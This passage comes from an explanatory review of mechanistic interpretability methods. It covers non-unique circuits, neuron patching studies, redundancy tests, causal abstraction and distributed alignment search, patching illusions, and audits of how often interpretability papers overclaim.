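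- Where in the network is the algorithm? The two algorithms had 159 perfect matches between them, and each matched in more than one place.

A single neuron can fit several interpretations. Suppose it adds two binary inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if any activity above 0 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Either interpretation is acceptable as long as the gates assigned to later neurons are consistent with it.

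When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 working circuits.

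These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. They aren't limited to the smallest circuits, so adding a harmless connection to a working circuit can produce another one. XOR is also an easy test to pass, since it has only four combinations of inputs. But the ambiguity arises because the criteria accept many simplified descriptions of the same calculation. Better measurements of the network wouldn't remove it, because the researchers already knew every weight.

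In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also consider the argument that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation is good enough for prediction or control. Whether it matters depends on the purpose. One working circuit may be enough to predict a model's answers, but an engineer who wants to disable a behaviour has to find every circuit that can produce it.

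### Twelve neurons and their 4,096 subsets

Nobody can list every explanation in a pretrained language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, after a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers asked the model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*, and it answered "Scar". When they removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons such a result requires, and whether different neurons could produce it.

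The first study used a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and ten questions about capital cities with two options each. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for their effect on the answer and measured the margin, which is the model's score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one. Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons cut the margin by 24%. By the usual standards, these neurons appeared to be part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

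But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activity had a typical size of 2.53 and usually varied by only 0.12 between questions. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but there is no evidence that the signal helps distinguish one capital from another. The random-neuron control couldn't show this because it only tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than others.

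The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these questions and tested each of three models on the 10 or 11 it could answer. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone, whose answer in this example is Simba. For most questions, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Replacing the values of random neurons never had this effect.

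Yavuz then tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group. In many chains, two subsets that shared no neurons could each flip the answer.

| Model | Chains flipped by all 12 neurons | Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | Flipped chains with non-overlapping flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

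This doesn't mean that these chains have two separate mechanisms. Suppose patching any of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3, patching any four neurons will flip the answer, so three separate groups of four can each do it. If the margin starts at 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the model's initial confidence differs.

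The results fit this explanation. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data. Adding up the effects of single neurons also predicted the effects of subsets well, although a subset's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum.

The study has other limits. It covers few chains, and its models have at most 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz chose the 12 candidates for their individual effects, so the study could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Part of the effect also came from simply disrupting the model. Patching in values unrelated to Simba, taken from a different chain's two-step question, typically cut the margin by 85% to 92%.

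The smallest circuit can be unique. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the Mary and John task in five models that have GPT-2 small's architecture and differ only in their random starting point. They swapped the outputs of attention heads between prompts and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. In each model, swapping exactly one pair of heads was enough to produce that answer more than 90% of the time, and no single head was enough. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads. At a threshold of 95%, some of the five models also needed three, so the smallest circuit depends on the threshold.

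Showing that a circuit works also takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller one does. One successful example is enough for the first claim. For the second, He and colleagues had to rule out every pair of heads in some larger models, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model.

### Do different circuits share one mechanism?

Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from earlier in the prompt. After a sequence like A B C D … A B C, the model should produce D. The words in each prompt came from one of four bands, based on their frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each model in each of these five conditions, which produced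 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands differed considerably. Any two shared between 37% and 76% of their combined edges, depending on the model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. A researcher could easily have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues measured sameness in three main ways:

- *Transfer.* They started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found only for one band, and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others. In the largest model, the gains were 75.6 and 73.3 percentage points. Across the five models, the average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.
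- *A shared core.* In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- *Swapped states.* They copied the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

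The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The finding that Pythia doesn't use a separate copying circuit for each frequency band therefore counts as tested structure, at least for circuits made of whole components and their connections.

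The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* claims more than this. If a model had two redundant ways to copy, both would probably work on rare and common words, so both would pass the transfer test. The state-swapping result doesn't rule out such redundancy either. Makou and colleagues report it for the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. At the last layer, the state probably contains the answer already, however the model arrived at it.

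Some of the differences come from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same band, yet these circuits worked about equally well on one another's data.

### Removing circuits separately and together

Researchers might find several circuits for one behaviour for two different reasons. The network may contain redundant mechanisms, each able to produce the behaviour on its own, and better methods would not change that. Or the network may have only one mechanism, but the scores may not be enough to single out one description of it. A stricter test might then rule some descriptions out.

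Researchers can tell these apart by keeping the edges that two circuits share and removing each circuit's other edges, first one circuit at a time and then both together.

| What the network contains | Remove the first circuit's own edges | Remove the second circuit's own edges | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant mechanisms that compensate for each other | Little change | Little change | Large loss |
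| One mechanism, described with different dispensable edges | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Contributions that add up | Some loss | Some loss | About the sum of the two losses |

The researchers should measure the margin as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone can suggest that two circuits back each other up when their contributions just add. If the margin is 5 and removing either set of edges lowers it by 3, the answer stays right after either removal, with a margin of 2, but becomes wrong after both, with a margin of −1. Removing the same number of random edges would show how much of the loss comes from general damage.

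If the losses are additive, the experiment doesn't settle whether to count the circuits as one mechanism or two. Researchers could then disrupt an intermediate step in one circuit and check whether the intermediate steps in the other change.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of redundancy in GPT-2 small. On the Mary and John task, the margin between the two names is normally 2.57. Removing the three main heads that supply the right name changes it by only 0.28. Removing those three and eight known backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component when researchers test components one at a time in an otherwise intact model.

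Neuroscientists have used the same design on mice, in an experiment described in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They briefly silenced a brain area that prepares movements. When they silenced it in one hemisphere, its normal activity quickly returned, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the animal had to move. The two sides were therefore partly redundant, and one could restore the other.

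Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that GPT-2 has many alternative circuits that are active in normal operation, not just backups. For the Mary and John task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges. Each circuit answered every prompt correctly by itself.

Their removal results suggest that these circuits are less independent than they look. Removing the first circuit takes out only 96 of the second's edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. The shared edges may be a bottleneck, like head C in the refusal example. Twenty circuits shared only 11 edges, but those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. But when Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits that avoided the three most important of these edges, so the bottleneck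 may be only partial.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing a circuit for the concept of animacy from each of four models, then running the same search for a second circuit and finding almost nothing that worked. This is evidence against a compact backup, but a model could still have redundancy spread across many weak connections, or a second route that shares an essential edge with the first.

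The shared-core experiment on Pythia comes close to the joint removal in the table. The experiment kept the edges found in at least three conditions and corrupted all the others, and the model still copied almost as well as with a full circuit. The edges found in only one or two conditions were therefore unnecessary, even as a group. But in the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of a circuit's accuracy. The circuits also depend on some of the edges found in three or four conditions, though not all on the same ones. If Pythia has redundant ways to copy, they could be among these edges, and removing the edges in groups would test this.

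## What does it show when a network matches a causal model?

Researchers who find a circuit know which components produce a behaviour, but not what those components compute. To find that out, they can write a simple algorithm for the task as a causal model and look for its variables inside the network. If the causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network, it is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

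Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make the best case for this approach in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). They argue that claims about a network's structure can face "the highest standard of rigorous falsification" because researchers can change any number inside the network. A causal abstraction predicts the output of a given intervention, so researchers can test it by making that intervention and checking whether the network's output matches.

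The weak point is that somebody has to find the variables first. A flexible enough search can make almost any algorithm fit.

### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b and then adds c. An *alignment map* specifies which part of the network's state corresponds to which variable. Here it assigns S to some location L.

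If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), S is 9 on the source. Setting S to 9 in the base run would change the answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers therefore copy the state at L from the source run into the base run and check whether the network outputs 12. This is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching with a result predicted in advance.

A single pair of inputs proves little, because with these numbers the network would also output 12 if L held b + c (11 + 1) or a + c (10 + 2). With the source (4, 6, 9), the hypotheses that L holds S, b + c or a + c predict different outputs (13, 16 and 15, respectively). If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, there are a million pairs of base and source, and the match is exact only if the predictions for both S and c are right for every pair.

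*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network gives the output the causal model predicts. Its lowest plausible value depends on the task. Two random pairs of digits have the same sum 6.7% of the time, so a patch that does nothing would score 6.7% here. In a task with two equally likely answers, it would score about 50%.

Even a perfect IIA for S doesn't show that the network has already added a and b at L. If L holds the two numbers separately, copying both gives the same answers as copying their sum. Researchers can check this by trying to copy a without b.

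The hypothesis that a network matches a causal model can fail in practice. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences built from a known logical structure. One, based on the language model BERT, was right 88% of the time, and its internal states partly matched a causal model of that structure. The other, an older kind of network called an LSTM, was right 46% of the time, and its internal states did not match the model.

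### Learning which directions to patch

A network can represent a variable across neurons that also carry other variables. Suppose one neuron holds S + 2c and another holds S − 2c. Their values are 9 and −3 for the base input and 21 and −3 for the source. Copying the first neuron's source value into the base run changes both S and c, so the answer is 15. Copying the second changes nothing. The average of the two neurons is S, so we can change S alone by copying the source average and keeping the base run's difference between the neurons. Their values become 15 and 3, which represent S = 9 and c = 3, and the answer is 12.

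*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns which combinations to copy. Researchers choose a layer and a number of directions. For a single direction d of length 1, the patched state is

h_base + d · (d·(h_source − h_base)).

The intervention replaces the base state's component along the direction d with the source state's component and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. Training adjusts d to make the network's output match the causal model's prediction, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs of base and source inputs.

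Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used DAS on a real version of the adding problem. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, a, b and c, each from 1 to 10, then tested several hypotheses at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could patch each number separately, so the network had not yet added them. By layer 11, they could patch only the complete sum. In between, every hypothesis about a partial sum fitted only some of the time. The best was a + b, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has access to a, but not c, when it processes b.

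One hypothesis, with a + b + c as its only intermediate variable, had a perfect IIA at every layer. It predicts only that copying enough of the state will produce the source's answer, which was true even in the early layers, where the network had not yet added any of the numbers. A high IIA is therefore stronger evidence when the causal model has more internal structure that could be wrong. Pîslar and colleagues suggest using the structured model only for the inputs it fits and the trivial one for the rest, then reporting how many inputs the structured model explains at a given IIA.

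### Any network, any algorithm

DAS uses a linear alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any network matches any algorithm for its task. The theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can;
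- different inputs produce different states at every layer;
- at every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The proof works by putting the algorithm into the map. Suppose the map turns each internal state into two numbers, p and q, each of which is enough to identify the whole input. Under the hypothesis, p represents S. Copying p from the source run into the base run then gives a combination of p and q that no ordinary input produces. The map has to turn this combination back into a network state, and the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which one.

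Since p identifies (4, 5, 6) and q identifies (1, 2, 3), the map's designer can work out that the algorithm's answer is 12, then pick any unused state from which the remaining layers output 12. There is always one available, because infinitely more states lead to each answer than there are combinations to place. The same trick works if p is supposed to represent b + c, whatever the network really does. Sofia's rule for what counts as an intervention guaranteed that her prediction came true in much the same way.

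The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used the Mary and John task, with a causal model whose only intermediate variable is the order of the names. IIA reached 100% with a flexible non-linear map, even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The random models also don't meet the definition of causal abstraction, which requires the network to agree with the causal model even without interventions. Without a patch, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the random model is as bad at the task as before. IIA doesn't detect this because it is calculated only from patched runs. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy would reveal the problem, but it wouldn't reveal when a network solves the task by a different algorithm.

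Learning a map can also be hard. In another task, one algorithm's IIA stayed around 50%, no better than chance, even with non-linear maps. The map could fit 1,000 training examples but not 1.28 million.

### Linear maps and new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues tests this well because they knew which algorithm each network used. The task was to decide whether A and B are both true or B and C are both true, where each letter stands for a comparison of two inputs. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "A or C", then checks whether B is also true. The two algorithms always give the same answer. They trained one network to store the intermediate variables of the first algorithm and another to store those of the second.

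| Network trained to use | Linear map: right algorithm | Linear map: wrong algorithm | Non-linear map: wrong algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | 100% | about 75% | almost 100% |
| "A or C", then B | 100% | about 65% | 100% |

Linear maps, unlike non-linear ones, identified the right algorithm, but this was an easy case for them because training had put each variable in its own set of neurons. A network that stores a variable in a non-linear way could follow an algorithm exactly and still get a low IIA with a linear map. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information this way. They also found that IIA with a linear map was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

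Another reply is to require success on new inputs, since a map that works like a lookup table should fail on them. The 100% result for random language models came from new sentences, but the same names appeared in training and testing. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names absent from the map's training data, they could no longer match the random model to the algorithm. The trained model still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one.

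Testing on new names therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which testing on new sentences did not. It doesn't necessarily show which algorithm the trained network uses. In the experiment with A, B and C, non-linear maps matched the wrong algorithm even though the test inputs were also new. Comparing rival algorithms under the same restricted kind of map is more informative.

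### The patching illusion

Linear maps can mislead in another way, which Makelov and colleagues called an interpretability illusion in 2023. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes their example, a three-neuron network. For an input x, the neurons hold x, 0 and x. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second, so it equals x. Only the third neuron contributes to the output, because the first is ignored and the second is always 0.

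Now take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, and patch the direction made of equal parts of neurons 1 and 2. This copies their average and keeps the difference between them:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source run | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base run after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output matches what the hypothesis "this direction represents x" predicts, and it would for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. But the patch didn't change the neuron that normally carries x to the output. It used the variation in neuron 1, which doesn't affect the output, to activate neuron 2, which is normally dormant. Copying either of those neurons alone would leave the output at 1.

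Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model doing the Mary and John task. Patching a learned direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole output increased it by 8%.

Wu and colleagues replied that such results may be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". This reply has some merit, because in the three-neuron network the direction does vary with x, and changing it does change the output. On ordinary inputs, the difference between neurons 1 and 2 cancels the direction's effect, so we could describe the network as having two opposed pathways.

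As with steering, though, controlling the output with a direction doesn't show that the network normally relies on that direction. If we deleted the first two neurons, every ordinary answer would stay the same.

### When a part does more than the whole

Researchers often treat a larger effect as better evidence that they have found a variable. Yet a learned direction can change the output more than copying the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how. If Δ is the difference between the source and base states, and w measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the state, then to first order

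effect of copying direction d = (w·d)(d·Δ)
effect of copying the whole state = w·Δ.

"To first order" means treating changes in the output as proportional to changes in the state. If we split the state into parts along perpendicular directions, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

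Copying the whole state in the three-neuron network raises the output by 4. The illusory direction contributes 4, the difference between neurons 1 and 2 contributes −4, and neuron 3 contributes 4. These contributions add up exactly because the network is linear. Copying only along the direction halfway between w and Δ would raise the output by 8.3, to 9.3, although the source's output is only 5.

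Tanyel and Ayvaz show the same thing in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that reads a movie review and completes "This movie is". They measured the total effect, which is how far replacing a positive review with a negative one shifts the model from "great" towards "terrible". Copying the model's whole state just before the output produces exactly this effect, but copying only one direction learned by DAS produced an effect three times as large.

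This happens because DAS usually optimises cross-entropy, which rewards a patch for raising the probability of the predicted answer all the way to 1, even if that probability is much lower when the model is given the source input itself. To first order, the largest effect a single direction can have is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole state, where θ is the angle between w and Δ (or between their averages, for many pairs of inputs). In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which allows a single direction to have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

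Across 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters, DAS found directions whose effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, from making the predicted answer as likely as possible to matching the total effect. From the same starting points, the learned directions typically had effects within about 3% of the total effect, so the excess had come mainly from the original objective.

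Inside the network, copying the direction DAS learned had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places tested. At the verb of the movie review in layer 10, copying the whole state produced 9% of the total effect, while copying the learned direction produced 86%. Most of that extra effect came from increasing later layers' attention to the verb. When DAS was instead trained to match the effect of copying the whole state at each place, most of the excess again disappeared.

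This also changes how to read CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating variables according to how large their effects are. DAS comes first, with a typical score two to three times that of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the comparison in six models and measured the effect of copying the whole state at the places where DAS did best. The entire lead of DAS came from its larger effect at those same places, not from finding better places to intervene.

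IIA doesn't always show when a DAS patch has a larger effect than patching the whole state. If both patches always produce the predicted answer, both score 100%, even if one pushes the output further. But at about half of the places where DAS had the larger effect, its IIA was also significantly higher.

### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check for any learned direction:

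1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with another part of the same layer, and take the larger result.
2. Report the direction's effect as a multiple of that. If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If copying the whole state has no clear effect but the direction does, don't treat the direction's effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

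They also advise repeating the patch with all later attention held fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

The check takes little compute and needs no further training, but it measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state and still be a reasonable description of the network. Makelov and colleagues validated one direction in the residual stream as faithful to the model's computation, although it reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

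The comparison also needs suitable pairs of inputs. In the adding example, copying a whole layer from (4, 5, 6) gives 15 because it also replaces c. A direction that correctly isolates S gives 12, and its higher IIA does not indicate inflation. If the source is (4, 5, 3) instead, only S differs between the runs, so the whole layer and the right direction should both give 12.

### Two inputs that are always equal

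A causal model can pass every test on the available inputs and still have the wrong variable as the cause. Suppose a network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. It copies X₁ to an intermediate variable and then to the output, and it never uses X₂. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Under one proposed hypothesis, X₂ determines the intermediate variable, which determines the output. The hypothesis correctly predicts every ordinary output and the result of every intervention on the intermediate variable, since setting that variable to 1 makes the output 1 in both the hypothesis and the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. But on the input (1, 0), the hypothesis predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

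The same could happen with the adding network if c always equalled a. The hypotheses S = a + b and S = b + c would then make the same prediction for every patch.

If we added the condition "when the two inputs are equal" to the hypothesis, its predictions would all be correct, but it would still be wrong about which input the network uses. New examples from the same data would not reveal the mistake, because the inputs would be equal in those too. To find it, researchers have to look for variables that always occur together in their data and construct inputs that separate them.

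### What a high score supports

How much a high IIA supports depends on what else the researchers report.

| Reported with the IIA | Explanation it helps to rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of map and the number of directions | A very flexible map supplied the algorithm | The direction may work through a dormant pathway |
| Results on new names or values, and on inputs that separate correlated variables | The map memorised its training inputs, or the variable is a stand-in for another | Another algorithm may fit the same inputs |
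| The same procedure on a random network, and each network's accuracy without patches | The map learned the task by itself | The trained network may use a different algorithm |
| The effect of copying the whole state | The objective inflated the effect | The direction may have the right effect for the wrong reason |

Suppose a paper on the adding network reports an IIA of 98% for S with a linear map, on combinations of numbers that were not used to train the map, while the same procedure scores 10% on a random network. Suppose also that on pairs with the same c, the learned direction has about the same effect as the whole state. The researchers can then claim, as tested structure, that intervening on this direction changes the answer as a change in a + b would, and they can expect the same on similar inputs.

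To show that the network normally computes its answer this way, the researchers would still need to check that the direction doesn't combine a part that doesn't affect the output with a part that never varies, as in the three-neuron network. They would also need to show that rival algorithms score clearly lower with the same kind of map, since two different algorithms matched the small XOR network perfectly.

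## How often do interpretability papers claim more than they tested?

In 2026, two position papers tried to measure how often interpretability researchers claim more than their experiments support. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them, while Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions that would justify a causal claim. Both papers found that overclaiming is common, but neither gives a reliable estimate of its frequency.

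### Comparing wording with method

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals. They placed each claim on the causal ladder twice, once based on its method and once based on its wording.

| Rung | Methods on this rung | Wording on this rung |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probing; recording when a latent is active | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
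| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method. "The model encodes grammatical number" has a gap of two rungs if the evidence is a probe, and "this is the circuit" has a gap of one if the evidence is patching. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. Most of these gaps (76) were one rung. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps.

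In papers that set out to discover circuits, an average of 64% of claims had a gap, compared with 35% in applied papers. The sample included only seven applied papers, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Joshi and colleagues suggest that applied researchers leave fewer gaps in their claims because they describe how well a system works and say little about mechanisms. One of their examples of good wording is "probes fail to generalise", from a paper on monitoring a deployed system.

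Language models did most of the coding, with Claude Opus 4.5 extracting claims from the papers and assigning the rungs. The researchers defined the rungs, reviewed worked examples and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. About 84% needed no correction, and most errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then coded all the claims again from identical instructions. Their agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Joshi and colleagues had set a target in advance of more than 0.6 for both. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5, now working from a fixed prompt without the human oversight of the first round, found a gap in 41.9% of claims. That is below the confidence interval, which reflects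 chance in the selection of papers but not differences between coders.

The result also depends heavily on the verb "encodes". The coding rules put it on the top rung, although Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often use it to mean only "is decodable from". Their checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom rung, so under the checklist the claim about grammatical number has no gap. The coding rules also treat "may encode" the same as "encodes".

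Joshi and colleagues tested a stricter rule that ignores any gap resting only on a conventional verb or on "the" in "the circuit". This removed 12 of the 99 gaps and lowered the rate to 47%. But they also say such wording accounts for most of the 76 one-rung gaps. That would be at least 39, and removing that many would lower the rate to 32%.

Some gaps result from how the ladder ranks claims. The rules put necessity on the top rung, so they count a gap when researchers ablate a component and call it necessary, even though rerunning a prompt without the component can test this directly. The audit can also miss overclaims. If researchers patch a direction and write that it "mediates" the output, the audit finds no gap because the wording matches the method, even if the patch works through a normally dormant pathway.

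Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. The figure measures what a hurried reader might take a sentence to mean. One paper they use as an example claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. This wording went beyond the paper's method, but several groups have independently replicated its findings.

### Validation is not identification

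Lin and Liu are less concerned with verbs than with missing assumptions. A validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness or a network's IIA, measures what happened when researchers intervened. To identify a mechanism, researchers also need a reason to think that other mechanisms would not have produced the same score. Lin and Liu summarise this as "Validation is not identification." In the small XOR network, for example, a perfect score was not enough to identify one circuit.

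A validation score can still help with identification if researchers also score the rival explanations, as Sutter and colleagues did when they compared two algorithms under linear maps.

Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, including several of the best known in the field. One person coded them all. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and three did so in part. The other two clearly separated validation from identification, and both were mainly about how validation can fail.

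Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately and say that the results don't estimate how common the problem is. Even a random sample of ten would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 25% of all papers had a section on assumptions, a random sample of ten would contain none about 6% of the time.

A paper can also address an assumption without giving it a section. Lin and Liu write that the 2023 paper on the circuit for the Mary and John task never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. But Joshi and colleagues cite the same paper to support their point that such pathways can exist.

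Two people independently coded 30 papers for the second audit. On a similar scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.56 on the kind of claim a paper made, 0.52 on whether it included a test that could have refuted its assumptions, 0.43 on whether it substituted validation for identification, and 0.26 on whether it disclosed its assumptions.

Lin and Liu's headline result is that none of the 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, so the count would have been 0 even if every paper had such a section in its main text. Lin and Liu disclose what the coders read, but they still describe the missing sections as their robust finding. One of them also coded 20 of the abstracts and again found no such section, but this adds no evidence because an abstract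 can't show whether the paper has one.

Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of 30 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how disagreements between the coders were resolved. By the lower count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did so, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu credit published work on patching illusions with making activation-patching researchers more careful. These figures describe abstracts, where authors may report a score and leave the assumptions for later in the paper.

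Lin and Liu argue that the coders' poor agreement about disclosure strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. That may be right, but vague coding rules would also produce poor agreement. Perfect agreement that the papers disclosed nothing would have supported their case too, so this part of the argument could hardly have failed.

### A rule for disclosing assumptions

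Lin and Liu propose that researchers who use causal language should

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions that the strategy needs;
4. test or stress at least one of them;
5. say how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

An invented abstract shows the difference this would make. The first version follows common practice:

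> We identify the refusal circuit in a small language model. Six attention heads encode whether a request is harmful and determine whether the model refuses. Copying their outputs from harmful prompts into harmless ones triggers a refusal 94% of the time, which confirms that we have found the mechanism.

The second version follows the rule:

> Using activation patching on one small language model, we show that copying the outputs of six attention heads from harmful prompts into harmless ones triggers a refusal 94% of the time, compared with 3% for six random heads. To conclude that these heads are the model's refusal mechanism, we would have to assume that (1) nothing else can trigger a refusal without them, (2) the copied outputs do not activate normally dormant pathways, and (3) our harmful and harmless prompts differ only in harmfulness. We tested the first assumption by copying the heads'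 outputs from harmless prompts into harmful ones. The model still refused 41% of the time, so it has some other way to refuse. We did not test the other two assumptions. If the copied outputs do activate dormant pathways, the heads may control refusals without normally producing them. If the prompts also differ in something else, such as tone, the heads may respond to that instead.

The second version is much longer, though most of it could go in the main text, since the rule requires only the first two items in the abstract. It is also less impressive, but an engineer who wants to stop this model from refusing can learn from it that changing these six heads won't be enough.

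Even without any of this, three edits to the first version's abstract would have closed the gap that Joshi and colleagues measure: replacing "encode" with "affect", replacing "the refusal circuit" with "a circuit", and dropping the last clause. The abstract would then claim less, but readers still wouldn't know about the other 41%. Joshi and colleagues go further in this respect in their checklist than in their audit. They ask researchers to list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the models and tasks to which the result applies.

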